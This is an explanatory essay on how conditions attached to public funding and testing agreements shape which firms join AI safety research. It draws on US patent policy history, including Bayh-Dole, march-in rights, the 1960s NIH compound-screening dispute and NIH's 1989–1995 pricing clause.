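# How government conditions on funding and computing time affect whether firms join AI safety research

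## How conditions on public money change a firm's decision to take part

Governments support research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) by paying grants, lending researchers time on public computers, and signing agreements under which public bodies test a company's models. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does much of this work by testing models and funding safety research. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, handles the testing agreements. This support usually comes with conditions, meaning duties or transfers of rights that a firm must accept to receive public money, computing time or a place in a programme. It is unclear whether these conditions deter the firms whose help the programmes need.

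Governments that fund AI safety research need firms for two reasons. Only the developer of an unreleased model can let others examine it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also employ many of the people who know how to train such models and where they fail. Patent data suggest that AI research has moved into private hands. *Bayh-Dole Patent Trends* (Abdulla and Corrigan, 2023) found that patents from federally funded research fell from 11% of US AI patents in 1989 to less than 3% in 2020. Many firms protect software by means other than patents, so these figures indicate the direction of the shift better than its size.

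A firm becomes a member of a programme by signing up. It participates only if it also contributes expertise, models or data. A firm can be a member without participating, because signing up requires almost nothing of it.

### The conditions and what they cost

Seven types of condition recur.

- Title and licences. Title is ownership of an invention and of any patent on it, and a firm that gives it up can no longer keep rivals from using the invention. Under a government licence the firm keeps title but the government may use the result without paying, so the firm loses a customer. Either term costs more if it reaches background intellectual property, meaning what the firm owned before the project or developed outside it. The UK Alignment Project, a grant fund for safety research, attaches a licence to its grants.
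- March-in rights. A US agency can require the owner of a federally funded invention to license it to others in defined circumstances, which makes the owner's exclusivity less certain and so less valuable to investors.
- Pricing or profit limits. These cut the return on the projects that succeed. A recent example is the proposal by the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that the government claim up to 50% of royalties on university patents from federally funded research, which Chan and Tierney (2026), in *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal*, discuss.
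- Publication. Rivals get the result for nothing, and attackers may learn how a safeguard works.
- Reporting and audit. The firm spends staff time on paperwork and opens internal records to officials.
- Limits on commercial use. A firm that may not put the results into a product has to pay for the same work again if it wants to sell it.
- Security or ownership rules. Vetting and nationality requirements narrow the range of people a firm can hire and investors it can approach.

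A firm pays reporting costs every year and can budget for them. March-in rights and licences are harder to budget for because they may never cost the firm anything, and if they do, the loss depends on how much the firm has at stake.

### The decision as a formula

A simple expected-value rule captures that difference. A firm joins if

*V* > *C* + *p* × *L*

where *V* is the value of the support to the firm, *C* is the cost of compliance, *p* is the probability that someone uses a right against the firm, and *L* is the loss if they do.

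Take two invented firms, each with an offer of £500,000 on identical terms.

| | Start-up | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of support | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| Compliance cost | £40,000 | £150,000 |
| Probability that a right is used | 5% | 2% |
| Loss if it is used | £2 million | £500 million |
| Expected loss | £100,000 | £10 million |
| Net result of joining | +£360,000 | −£9.65 million |

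The start-up joins even though it faces the higher probability, and it would still join at any probability below 23%. The frontier developer stays out. Halving its paperwork would save it £75,000 but would not change its decision. To bring it in at a 2% risk, the government would have to offer more than £10.15 million or cap the loss at £17.5 million. Alternatively, it could narrow the right enough to bring the probability below 0.07%.

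Conditions on public money have a selection effect, because they change which kinds of firm take part regardless of how they affect the total number. A programme could receive more applications than it can fund, yet none from firms with unreleased models.

Money is unlikely to close the gap. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed source for its figure of $10 billion in OpenAI revenue from July to September 2026. Its rival Anthropic reported about $17 billion, though the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, no higher than two months before. At $1.30 to the pound, a £500,000 grant equals roughly nine minutes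 of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue and five minutes of Anthropic's. A grant ten times as large would equal less than an hour and a half of OpenAI's.

So if a frontier developer joins a safety programme, *V* is probably a non-cash benefit. It might be knowledge that only the government holds, such as classified information about threats, or goodwill with officials who may later regulate the firm. Such benefits don't appear in a grant budget, but they can outweigh a large *p* × *L*. The formula also leaves out what the firm could do without the government. A company that can easily pay for the research itself should count only what public support adds. The value of *p* is the firm's own estimate, usually made by its lawyers, of something that may never have happened before.

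### Five responses

A firm that dislikes the terms need not walk away. It has five options.

A firm can join as asked, or it can contribute only its less valuable work and keep the rest outside the project. The second option is standard legal advice. National Law Review's *Government-Funded Inventions and iEdison*, a guide for recipients of US federal funding, advises companies with other sources of money to build their key intellectual property outside government projects and use public funds for other purposes.

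It can bargain, if the programme has room for negotiation and the firm has something the government wants.

A firm can accept the terms and then under-report its federal funding. *Intellectual Property* (2026), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, notes that some patents that may have come from federally funded work don't disclose the funding, or disclose it incorrectly. GAO does not say how much of this is deliberate, and some of the errors are surely clerical.

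A firm can also refuse public money and do the work privately. The research may still happen, but the government has no say in it and may not see it.

If it is known which firms the government invited, a list of members shows which ones refused, but it does not show whether a member is holding back its best work or failing to report it.

### Gans and Murray's model

The two-firm example covers a single offer. *Funding Scientific Knowledge* (Gans and Murray, 2011) models the choice across a population of research projects and examines how different funding terms affect openness as well as uptake.

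Each project in their model has two values, which vary independently between 0 and 1. The first, *v*, is its immediate commercial and social value. The second, *b*, is its benefit to later science, which arises only if the scientist publishes. The scientist also receives *b* as professional credit. Every project costs the same amount, *k*. A firm that commercialises the result without competition captures a share *μ* of *v*. If a rival enters, each firm captures a smaller share, *β*. Publication lowers the rival's cost of entry by *d*, and a patent blocks entry with probability *ρ*.

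These pieces give openness a price. Because the rival's cost is spread evenly between 0 and 1, publication raises the chance of entry by *d* whenever the patent fails to block it. Entry costs the firm (*μ* − *β*)*v*. The expected cost of publishing is therefore

(1 − *ρ*) × *d* × (*μ* − *β*) × *v*

and the firm and scientist gain jointly from publishing if *b* is larger than this, provided the project still covers its capital costs. One consequence is that stronger patents can produce more publication, since the firm has less to fear from a rival who reads the paper. Another is that private backers will fund many projects with high *v* and high *b*, and allow publication, with no public money at all.

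Gans and Murray then add a public funder with a limited budget. It can judge *b* by peer review but cannot see *v*, and it always insists on publication. They compare three sets of terms:

- No patents and no commercial income. A project takes the money if no private backer would fund it, or if the credit from publishing exceeds the profit it would make privately. Work that private backers would fund and publish stays private. More projects go ahead than under private funding alone, and scientists publish more of them. But some projects that the funder would like to see published turn the money down and stay secret.
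- Commercial income but no patents. More of the commercially promising projects accept. Public money now displaces more private money, so fewer projects go ahead in total. Some additional results become public, mostly of low scientific value, and competition in the resulting products becomes more likely.
- No restriction except publication. Every project that private backers would have funded and published takes public money if it can get it. For those projects the public pays and gains no extra disclosure.

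The suggested remedy is to offer a choice of two grants. The funder pays the full cost of projects that give up patents and commercial use, but only part of the cost of projects that keep them. Publication is compulsory under both. Applicants then choose the grant that suits their project, and the budget funds more projects than it would under unrestricted grants.

In Gans and Murray's model, firms with commercially valuable projects turn down restrictive money, which saves public funds for work that nobody else would pay for. Gans and Murray call this a natural screen. For an AI safety programme that needs access to a frontier developer's models, the same screen is a problem because it removes the participants the programme most needs. The problem grows where safety work is also commercially valuable, as with a training method that makes a model both safer and more useful to customers.

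The model applies imperfectly to firms deciding whether to accept public money, because it concerns academic scientists choosing between funders and assumes that firms gain nothing from publication. Gans and Murray themselves describe that assumption as extreme, since firms also publish to attract staff and build a reputation. The model also includes nothing like letting a government tester into an unreleased system. Still, unlike the simple formula, it accounts for the fact that a refusal does harm only to the extent that the firm would not have done and shared the work anyway.

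### The Bayh-Dole Act

The best-known conditions on public money are those in the US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which Congress passed after complaints that federally owned inventions were going unused. The act first applied to small firms, universities and other non-profits, and Abdulla and Corrigan note that later executive orders extended its benefits to large businesses.

Under the Act's main provision, a recipient of federal money may keep title to what it invents. The Act applies to any invention that the recipient conceives, or first actually reduces to practice (roughly, makes work), during the funded project. An idea that predates the grant can therefore fall under the Act if the firm first makes it work with federal money, as National Law Review points out. This gives a firm with half-tested ideas a reason to keep them away from a funded project.

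In return, the firm must disclose each invention to the agency within two months of the inventor's written report to the firm's patent staff. It then has two years to decide whether to keep title, and normally one more year to file for a patent, which must state that federal money supported the work. If the firm misses the deadline for disclosing the invention or for choosing to keep title, the government may take title (Contreras, 2022, *Academic Technology Transfer*). The agency may also ask for annual reports on how the firm is using the invention. Anyone who receives an exclusive licence to use or sell the invention in the United States must manufacture it substantially there, unless the agency grants a waiver.

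The government also receives a permanent, royalty-free licence to use the invention or have others use it on its behalf. This matters little to the owners of most technologies, because the government does not seek to compete in commercial markets. It matters a great deal when the government is the main customer, because the owner cannot use the patent to stop an agency from hiring someone else to make the product.

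Agencies can depart from these default terms in "exceptional circumstances". The Department of Energy did so in 2020 for quantum information science, reserving the power to take ownership if contractors failed to meet domestic manufacturing requirements.

### March-in rights

March-in is the condition that firms and universities complain about most loudly, and no agency has ever used it. GAO lists the four grounds on which an agency may require a licence:

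- the owner has not taken, and will not soon take, effective steps to bring the invention into practical use;
- the owner or licensee is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need;
- the owner or licensee is not meeting requirements for public use that federal regulations specify;
- an exclusive licensee has broken the domestic manufacturing agreement, or the owner never obtained one.

If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself. Since 1980, agencies have received about a dozen petitions to march in and have declined them all.

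In one of these petitions, in 2010, three patients with Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to act on a shortage of the drug Fabrazyme. Contamination at the manufacturer, Genzyme, had cut supply to about 30% of what patients needed, and no other approved enzyme therapy existed in the United States. Contreras recounts that NIH still refused, reasoning that a licence would not help because another manufacturer would need years of clinical studies and regulatory approval before it could sell anything. But NIH did ask the patent's owner, Mount Sinai School of Medicine, for monthly reports on the shortage, and promised to reconsider if another company came forward with a workable plan. Its right to require a licence therefore gave it some leverage even though it did not use that right.

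The most recent dispute is about price. In December 2023 NIST published draft guidance that would let agencies consider a product's price when deciding whether to march in. GAO counted 51,762 comments on the draft. About 91% were in favour, mostly from people worried about the cost of medicines. Universities submitted 52 comments, all opposed, and warned in 29 of them that companies might stop licensing federally funded inventions. Most of the other opponents whose comments GAO sampled argued that even a small perceived risk of intervention could discourage investment. As of December 2025, NIST had no timeline for finishing the guidance because agencies had not reached a consensus.

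GAO concludes that only hypothetical effects can be discussed, because no agency has used its march-in rights. The comments record predictions by interested parties but don't document any firm that declined to take part.

The US government has never used its march-in rights, and a firm's estimate of the risk that it will depends on whether the firm counts patents or petitions. GAO found 129,643 US patents with application dates from 2000 to 2024 that disclose federal support. Zero uses among that many patents suggests a risk of a few in 100,000 at most, far below the 0.07% at which the invented frontier developer would accept. But a firm that expects its patent to be valuable enough to draw a petition will count petitions instead. None of the twelve petitions led to march-in, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 20%, even assuming that the petitions were independent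 of each other. That assumption is generous, because several concerned the same prostate cancer drug. Both calculations also assume that future governments will behave like past ones. Jones Day's *Unintended Consequences* (2026) interprets recent announcements by the US administration as a sign that it may use the threat of march-in as leverage over contractors and grantees.

March-in applies only to patents that arise from federal funding, which limits what a firm can lose. A firm that surrounds a funded patent with privately funded ones keeps most of its protection. One study in GAO's review found that of 883 drugs approved between 1985 and 2022, only 18 relied entirely on patents with federal support. A frontier AI developer has even less to lose from march-in, because much of its value lies in trained models, code and trade secrets, which a patent licence does not transfer. Conditions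 on data, publication and access are likely to matter more to such a firm.

### What good evidence would need

Showing that conditions deter firms requires a change in terms. Otherwise, a firm's absence could equally reflect a lack of interest or spare staff. Gans and Murray proposed treating the Bayh-Dole Act as such an experiment, because it moved universities roughly from the most restrictive case in their paper to the least restrictive. They knew of no evaluation that had captured the Act's full effect. The studies they cite found little sign that it changed the number or mix of university research projects. University patenting rose after 1980, but partly for other reasons.

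Researchers therefore also need a comparison group of similar firms or programmes whose terms stayed the same over the same years. This is especially important in AI because the industry has grown so quickly that membership of almost any programme could have risen, whether its conditions attracted firms or put them off.

The hardest part is measuring how much a firm contributes. Membership lists don't show whether a firm sends its second-best work. Patent counts miss firms that leave federal support off their applications and firms that never patent. GAO cites one estimate that only half of firms doing research and development patent their innovations. Better measures for AI safety would include the staff time a firm commits, the unreleased models it opens to testers and how early it does so, and the data it shares. A researcher would also want to know what the firms that refused did instead,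 and whether they published it.

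## Patent ownership rules in US-funded research since the 1960s

Before 1980 the US government had no single rule on who owned the inventions it paid for. The Department of Defense normally let its contractors keep title. The Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), which included NIH, usually decided case by case after an invention was made. In 1962 NIH changed the terms for drug companies that tested compounds for university chemists, and most of the companies stopped doing so.

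### The drug companies' refusal to screen compounds

Medicinal chemists make new compounds in the hope that some will become drugs. A new compound first needs screening, a quick check for biological activity, and promising ones then need testing in animals and people. University chemists had no means of screening their compounds widely, so before 1962 drug companies did it free of charge, usually on a verbal understanding. GAO's *Problem Areas Affecting Usefulness of Results of Government-Sponsored Research in Medicinal Chemistry* (August 1968) gives the fullest account of how this arrangement broke down.

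In return for screening compounds, a company gained certain rights to develop and market the promising ones, which it had not paid to make. The *Government Patent Policy Study* (1968), which a federal committee commissioned from the Boston consulting firm Harbridge House, gives the average cost of making one compound as about $3,000. Companies also used the screening service to get to know professors and recruit their graduate students.

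On 27 February 1962 NIH told its staff to hold back grants in this field until the chemist, the university and any drug company screening the compounds had all accepted an amended patent agreement. NIH's *PHS Patent Policy Relating to Industrial Screening of Compounds* (1962) contains the wording. Its main terms were these:

- The Surgeon General, who headed the part of HEW that included NIH, would decide whether anyone should patent an invention from the funded work and who would hold the rights.
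- The company had to report its test results promptly to the chemist, along with any information the government needed for its own patent application. It could not disclose the results elsewhere for 12 months without everyone's consent.
- The company could patent new uses that it found for a compound at its own expense, but not if the chemist had contributed to the discovery, if the patent would hamper the compound's intended use, or if the new use fell "within the field of research work supported by the grant".
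- The government would receive an irrevocable, royalty-free licence under any new-use patent that the company obtained.

The clause about the field of research caused much of the trouble. The field of a grant to study drugs for high blood pressure might be one family of compounds or all of heart medicine, and a company could not know which before it signed. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association told GAO that its members had declined to sign because they were unsure of their new-use rights, and that they had stopped screening compounds from NIH-funded research.

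Harbridge House interviewed staff at five drug companies and recorded two further worries. Companies thought they might lose control over testing and the reporting of results. They also feared what they called contamination. If a company screened a chemist's compound, found it useful in an area the company was already researching, and used some of what it had learned, HEW might claim rights in a product the company later sold.

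Contamination explains why companies turned down free compounds. If a company saved $3,000 on a compound but risked a product worth, say, $10 million, it would break even at a 0.03% chance of losing the product, before counting the cost of screening. A company could therefore have reason to refuse even if it thought HEW was unlikely to make such a claim.

HEW denied that it had changed its policy. Grant applications had contained a clause on invention rights since the 1940s, and the department told GAO that the new form merely put the parties' existing positions in writing. Even if that was true, drug companies had not had to sign such a form before. The government also tightened its procedures for reporting inventions in 1962, so companies and chemists faced more than one change at once.

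### The evidence that the agreement drove firms away

GAO reviewed about $4.6 million in grants to 38 chemists at 10 institutions in California, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin. Chemists at eight of the institutions had difficulty getting compounds screened. GAO gave no total for the companies that refused or the compounds that went untested, so the evidence for the scale of the withdrawal comes from the trade association's statement and individual cases.

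A company had promised one chemist, whom GAO credited with discovering at least two drugs, that it would test his blood-pressure compounds up to the point of clinical investigation. The company withdrew after the 1962 agreement. He could not get adequate screening for 21 compounds, or any at all for 14 others, and he did not apply to renew his grant. Another chemist had a company's commitment until May 1962, when the company told him it opposed signing the agreement. He switched from developing new drugs to studying how existing ones work. Harbridge House met a senior researcher who had several dozen cartons of untested compounds, containing about 750 bottles.

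The alternatives to the drug companies' free testing were poor. Government centres screened compounds for activity against cancer and malaria, which was little help to a chemist whose compound might treat epilepsy or depression. NIH published a list of other testing laboratories in 1963, but several drug companies advised it to leave them out. One university calculated that commercial testing would cost $30,000 to $50,000 and use up nearly all of a grant. The Deputy Surgeon General saw merit in the university's request to return to the free service but replied that he had no alternative to the new clause.

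The timing suggests that the agreement caused the withdrawal. By May 1962 an NIH committee was already complaining that the patent rule was "depriving medicinal chemists of the most important source of help" in finding out what their compounds did. Five months later, Congress passed a law requiring drug makers to prove that new drugs work. That law raised the cost of drug development and might otherwise explain why companies lost interest.

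Compounds made without government money provide a rough comparison, because drug companies still accepted those from university chemists. One professor told Harbridge House that he kept a card file to track which compounds from his laboratory he could send to drug companies and which, because of how the work was funded, he could send only to government or university screeners.

Much of the evidence comes from chemists who wanted their free service back and an industry that wanted better terms, which weakens it. But GAO and Harbridge House also drew on files from the time. Few other studies of conditions on research money identify specific terms, the date they changed and firms that left soon afterwards.

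### The revised agreement of 1967

HEW changed the form in 1967. NIH's *Patent Agreement* is an undated blank form, but its terms match the revision that GAO describes. It gave the company exclusive patent rights to any new use that the company discovered and made work at its own expense, unless the chemist or a colleague was a co-inventor. It no longer made an exception for the grant's field of research. For new uses, the company had to hand over results only if they drew on the chemist's data or suggestions. The government kept its free licence.

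Screening partly resumed. Chemists and companies signed 53 agreements on the new form during 1967, and HEW told GAO that some in the industry found it acceptable. The trade association's president called the form a much needed improvement, but the association still wanted clearer rules on who counted as a co-inventor and who owned the first use a company found for a compound. NIH made about 560 medicinal chemistry grants in fiscal year 1967. If each agreement covered a different grant, fewer than one grant in ten had one, though not every grant produced compounds that needed screening. GAO thought it was too early to judge the result, and no one had counted the informal arrangements from before 1962.

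The companies that signed in 1967 accepted a government licence much like the one in the 1962 form, so the licence alone probably had not kept them away. HEW had removed a clause that applied to research the companies paid for themselves. This is consistent with firms being more willing to share publicly funded inventions with the government than to risk their background intellectual property.

HEW was also slow to settle ownership. Between 1962 and mid-1965, grant recipients reported 682 inventions, and HEW assigned the rights to recipients in only one situation. *The Patent Policy of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare* (1977), a draft internal history by HEW, dates the first complaints about HEW's failure to use its discretion to assign rights to 1962. In January 1966 a university asked for title to a group of steroid inventions. At least 14 companies had expressed interest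 in licences, but a university official said none would develop the inventions without exclusive rights. HEW took 18 months to agree, by which time no company had started work and the inventor had lost interest. After GAO raised the matter, HEW moved faster, and by November 1967 it had assigned rights in seven of the nine petitions pending that January.

### Which firms refused government contracts

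The medicinal chemistry case concerns one industry that was unusually dependent on patents. The federal committee that hired Harbridge House wanted to know whether the same thing happened in other industries, and how patent rules affected competition and the commercial use of inventions.

Harbridge House spent 18 months on the work. It sent questionnaires about government-sponsored inventions patented in 1957 and 1962, and for agencies with few patents it covered 1956 to 1966. It received replies for about 60% of the inventions, but from only 192 of the 463 contractors. It then did case studies, including interviews at 21 companies that had used their inventions either heavily or lightly.

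The questionnaire could not measure refusals, because a firm that turned down a contract had no invention from it to be asked about. To study participation, Harbridge House instead examined 21 NIH grants and 24 Department of the Interior contracts in which officials already knew of some reluctance or refusal. In 19 of the 21 NIH cases, a drug company had refused to work with a university scientist. Because the cases were selected this way, they can't show how often firms refused, and Harbridge House warned against treating them as typical even of the two agencies. It added that such cases are hard to find because contractors don't like to blame a potential customer's general policy when they decline.

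So the study cannot show how often firms refused contracts over patents. It is more useful on which firms did so. Harbridge House found large differences in what companies wanted patents for:

| Type of firm | Main use of patents | Likely response to government terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly a government contractor | Recognition for its technical staff | Unlikely to refuse |
| Maker of complex systems such as aircraft or computers | Freedom to design, and trading licences with rivals | Unlikely to refuse, but may have trouble with subcontractors |
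| Firm that holds patents defensively | Keeping its choice of products open | Chooses research areas carefully and may decline some |
| Research-intensive or new technical firm | An exclusive position in new products | May decline work that conflicts with its private research |
| Firm that follows this policy most strictly | Control of its core products | Secures its patents before signing, or isolates government work |

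Moving down the table, firms have more private research to protect, which produces the same selection effect as in the two-firm example.

Harbridge House found that when firms isolated their government work from their commercial work, few technical ideas passed between the two. It thought the government might lose relevant expertise even from firms that had signed contracts with it.

Firms reacted most sharply when an agency asked for rights in patents they already owned. Interior Department officials read some of the department's statutes as requiring this, and several organisations hesitated or refused. Firms also complained of a "peephole" effect, in which the government gained rights in the results of their private work. A rule that Bayh-Dole later kept had a similar effect, because it covered any invention first made to work with government money, even if a firm had developed the idea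 at its own expense.

Harbridge House also found that many firms were willing to accept terms they disliked. Most firms without a large private investment to protect thought the technical skills they gained from government research justified taking part. This supports a narrower claim than industry lobbyists usually made: ownership terms kept some firms away in some fields, and those fields sometimes mattered to the programme.

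### The 28,000 government patents

Supporters of reform in the late 1970s relied on the statistic that the government owned about 28,000 patents and had licensed fewer than 5% of them. They took this as proof that inventions went to waste when the government owned them.

The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg pointed out in 1996 that the sample was badly skewed, because many of the patents came from defence contractors who could have taken title themselves but chose not to. If a company that knows an invention well does not want to own it, few others are likely to want a licence.

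Harbridge House's older data support her objection. Of the 2,024 contractor inventions for which it had information, 251, or about 12%, had reached commercial use. So most inventions had not reached commercial use, even under rules that often let the inventing firm keep the patent. Industrial contractors accounted for 200 of the 251, and they owned 193 of those 200.

Owning the patents may have persuaded those contractors to invest. But they may also have claimed the inventions they already expected to sell and left the others to the government. The reasons companies gave for not using inventions favour this second explanation. Over 70% of the reasons they ranked as most important concerned limited commercial potential, as one would expect of equipment designed for military needs.

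Government ownership did not prevent commercial use when an agency had developed something civilians wanted. The Department of Agriculture sponsored pilot production of potato flakes and tested demand in supermarkets, and food companies then made the flakes without exclusive rights. By the end of 1966, firms with non-exclusive licences to government inventions in the study had sold $210 million of products, about half of it from three patents on making potato flakes. The steroid case was different because a drug needs years of costly testing before anyone can sell it, and a company that pays for those tests wants to prevent others from copying the drug.

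The 5% figure therefore greatly overstates what private ownership would have achieved. It is also poor evidence about whether firms take part in funded research, because the defence contractors who left patents with the government had already taken the contracts and done the research.

### The 1980 Act and the extension to large firms

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let recipients of federal research funding own the patents on inventions they made with it. The Act covered only small firms and non-profits, but in February 1983 President Ronald Reagan told agencies to treat large firms the same way as far as the law allowed.

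The medicinal chemistry case was part of the argument for the Act. Elmer Staats, the head of GAO who had sent the 1968 report to Congress, was the first to testify on the bill. IPWatchdog's *Analysis of March-In Rights Guidance Marks a Sad Day for the GAO* (2026), an opinion piece, credits Staats with explaining why NIH research was producing no drugs and with helping to end the economic troubles of the 1970s. His 1968 report supports a narrower claim, since it showed that chemists had lost a testing service and that some had given up on drug development as a result. It did not estimate how many drugs patients lost or any effect on the economy.

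The 1983 extension is a weak test of whether ownership attracts large firms, because the Defense Department had normally let its contractors keep title for decades. For much of the research that large firms did for the government, the change confirmed existing practice. Any effect on participation would have been greatest at civilian agencies that had previously taken title, so an evaluation would need to separate those agencies from the rest.

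### Reporting inventions and declining title

Bayh-Dole requires recipients of federal funding to acknowledge that support in their patents, but many appear not to. In *Accountability in Patenting of Federally Funded Research* (2012), Arti Rai and Bhaven Sampat found that 43% of the patents they examined acknowledged federal support, although the government funded about 60% of academic biomedical research.

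If federal money and other money were equally likely to lead to patents, about 60% of the patents should have carried an acknowledgement, and more than a quarter of those lacked one. The true share could be lower, because companies may pay for university research that is closer to a product and so more likely to produce patents. It could also be higher, because many projects combine several sources of money, and an invention can require an acknowledgement even if a federal grant paid for only part of the work. The gap is a good reason to suspect widespread under-reporting, but it gives only a rough idea of the amount and doesn't show how much of it is deliberate.

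Some researchers deliberately avoided the patent rules in the 1960s. One professor told Harbridge House that he pooled his industrial and NIH money and bought what he needed with whichever grant required less paperwork. He conceded that this might allow the Surgeon General to claim any of his inventions, but thought the Surgeon General was unlikely to find out. Another researcher, who followed the rules, said that keeping equipment, materials and animals separate sometimes took half the time he had set aside for research. A reporting rule that officials rarely check therefore puts more work on honest participants than on careless ones.

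Today's rules are simpler, but as of April 2026 agencies had not finished moving their invention reporting to a single website, iEdison. A July 2023 executive order had directed nine major agencies to complete the move by the end of 2025.

Recipients can still decline title to an invention after reporting it. GAO's *Funding Recipients Keep Most Federally Funded Inventions, but Some Cited Reporting Challenges* (2026) found that they did so for about 21% of inventions in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, most often because they saw little commercial potential. According to *Why Universities and Companies Give Up Ownership of Federally Funded Inventions*, an unsigned blog post on GAO's findings, the rate was 28% for large firms, 23% for non-profits, 20% for state government organisations and 8% for small for-profit firms.

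The gap between 28% and 8% is better explained by how large and small firms use patents than by large firms disliking the conditions more. A co-founder of one small company told GAO that its entire strategy was to patent and license federally funded inventions. A large firm has other products to sell and can do without a weak patent. Declining title would also be an odd protest against the government's rights, since it lets the government take ownership of the whole invention. By that point, the firm has already taken the money, done the work and reported the invention.

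Some recipients also declined title because they planned to release software as open source and saw no use for a patent. Recipients in an AI safety programme that funds openly shared testing tools would probably do the same, so many could decline title even while participating enthusiastically.

### The Energy Department's manufacturing condition

Bayh-Dole's standard rule on domestic manufacture binds only exclusive licensees. In June 2021 the Department of Energy extended a stricter rule, which it had already adopted for quantum research, to most of its science and energy programmes. Funding recipients, and companies that license or buy their inventions, must now manufacture products based on those inventions substantially in the United States, even products for sale abroad, unless the department grants a waiver.

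Firms can predict the cost of this condition more easily than that of march-in rights. A firm whose only factory is in Germany knows it will need either a waiver or a US factory. In the formula from the previous section, *p* is high for that firm and close to zero for one that already manufactures in Ohio. The condition should therefore discourage companies with foreign plants or suppliers and have little effect on their domestic competitors.

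No one appears to have measured whether the Energy Department's manufacturing condition drives firms away. A researcher could compare applications to the department from firms with overseas plants before and after June 2021, then check whether the same firms' applications to agencies that kept the standard rule also changed. Counting applications to the Energy Department alone would be misleading, because in November 2021 Congress gave it tens of billions of dollars for new programmes, which would have attracted more applicants even if the condition had deterred some.

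## The NIH reasonable pricing clause, 1989 to 1995

In 1989 NIH adopted a rule that a company wanting exclusive rights to an NIH invention might have to justify the price of the resulting product. It dropped the rule in April 1995. Few conditions on research support have had such a clear start and end, and opponents of drug-price controls still cite this one as proof that such conditions drive companies away. Their main evidence is that NIH signed an average of 32 research agreements a year under the rule and 153 in 1997, but all of that increase came from a type of agreement that did not exist before 1996. What companies and NIH scientists said and did is better evidence that the rule deterred some of the companies.

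### What the clause required

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a US contract for joint research with a federal laboratory. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and licences, but not money. Congress authorised these agreements in 1986, and NIST later used them for its AI consortium. A company that signed a CRADA with NIH received an option to negotiate a licence to anything NIH's scientists invented during the project, without competing for it.

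The pricing clause applied to a partner company only if it then took an exclusive licence. It also applied to exclusive licences for inventions that NIH had made without a partner. In both cases the Public Health Service, NIH's parent body, could ask the company for confidential documents showing a "reasonable relationship" between the product's price, the public investment in it, and the public's health and safety needs. The standard licence, which NIH (1994) reproduced in the reports of two advisory panels, still allowed the company a reasonable profit and barred any agency from setting or dictating the product's price.

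The clause did not define "reasonable", gave no method for weighing a price against public investment, and set no procedure or penalty for a company whose evidence was inadequate. A company signing a CRADA usually did not know whether the work would produce an invention, let alone what a fair price for it might be ten years later.

The clause was a response to the price of AZT, the first drug found to slow the replication of HIV. Burroughs Wellcome launched it in 1987 at $8,000 to $10,000 per patient per year. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, had helped develop it, and patients and members of Congress were angry that the public had to pay so much. But NIH had neither a CRADA nor an exclusive licence with Burroughs Wellcome, so the clause would not have covered AZT.

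### How NIH applied it to ddI and Taxol

Two drugs reached the market under versions of the clause, and Bristol-Myers Squibb sold both.

The company, then called Bristol-Myers, licensed the HIV drug ddI from NIH in January 1988, while NIH was still working out its policy. *Pricing of Drugs Developed with Public Funds* (Love, 1994) compares the licence's wording with NIH's later standard clause. Love found that the licence required evidence of a reasonable relationship between price and health needs but, unlike the later clause, did not mention the public investment. At the time, James Love directed the Taxpayer Assets Project, which Ralph Nader had founded to monitor how the government disposed of public property.

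Under the ddI licence, the government could penalise Bristol-Myers for failing to provide the evidence by licensing other manufacturers (Love, 2024, *Comments on NIH Proposal to Require License Holders to Provide Access Plans*). The company launched ddI in 1991 at a lower price than AZT. NIH had also kept the option of ending the company's exclusivity after ten years, and did so in 2001.

For Taxol, a cancer drug, the 1991 CRADA required only that Bristol-Myers Squibb consider public investment and health needs when setting a price, and did not mention evidence. The National Cancer Institute sent the company a list of 15 other drugs and asked it to charge no more for a month of Taxol than their median price. The company set its price just under the median. Critics pointed out that it was charging $4.87 a milligram for a drug the government had been making for $0.25, and that comparing Taxol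 with other cancer drugs ignored who had paid for the research.

Zola Horovitz, Bristol-Myers Squibb's vice president for business development, told Congress in January 1993 that the Taxol process had "worked exceptionally well" and should be the standard for other CRADA products. A month later, NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, told a Senate committee that the clause was "a spiritual statement" with no means of enforcement.

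Companies feared the clause even though NIH's own director thought it had no force, partly because a later director might have enforced it. Members of Congress could also use the clause against a company even if NIH didn't. A patient group, Direct Action for Treatment Access, told NIH in 1994 that big drug companies wanted to avoid what Bristol-Myers had endured from Representative Ron Wyden, whose subcommittee held hearings on Taxol. A company estimating *p*, the chance that someone would use the clause against it, probably faced a higher risk of a hostile hearing than of enforcement by NIH.

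### The companies that refused

The best-known refusals are reported second-hand. In October 1993 the journal *Science* reported that, according to NIH officials, Merck, Pfizer, Abbott and Upjohn had told the agency they would sign no new CRADAs unless it removed the clause. Regeneron, a biotechnology company, quoted the article in a letter to NIH's first advisory panel. That panel, which included employees of Pfizer and Upjohn, confirmed in its report that several companies represented on it had said they would sign no more agreements containing the clause. The panel put the number of unwilling companies at about ten.

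Ten firms is a small share of an industry that included about 1,300 small biotechnology firms. But the four that *Science* named were among the largest drug companies, with many compounds of their own and enough money to develop them without NIH. The clause may therefore have greatly changed which firms signed agreements while changing the number of agreements very little.

A firm could refuse to sign a CRADA and still contribute to NIH research, as Regeneron did. The company had collaboration agreements with 372 investigators around the world. In the previous year it had begun two projects with NIH scientists under a different kind of agreement, which gave it no first option on inventions. For one of these, a study of brain damage after cardiac arrest, it had supplied know-how, help and materials that it valued at over $300,000, and it planned to send materials worth a further $1.2 million.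 Regeneron expected no patentable invention from that study, so it gave up little by forgoing the option.

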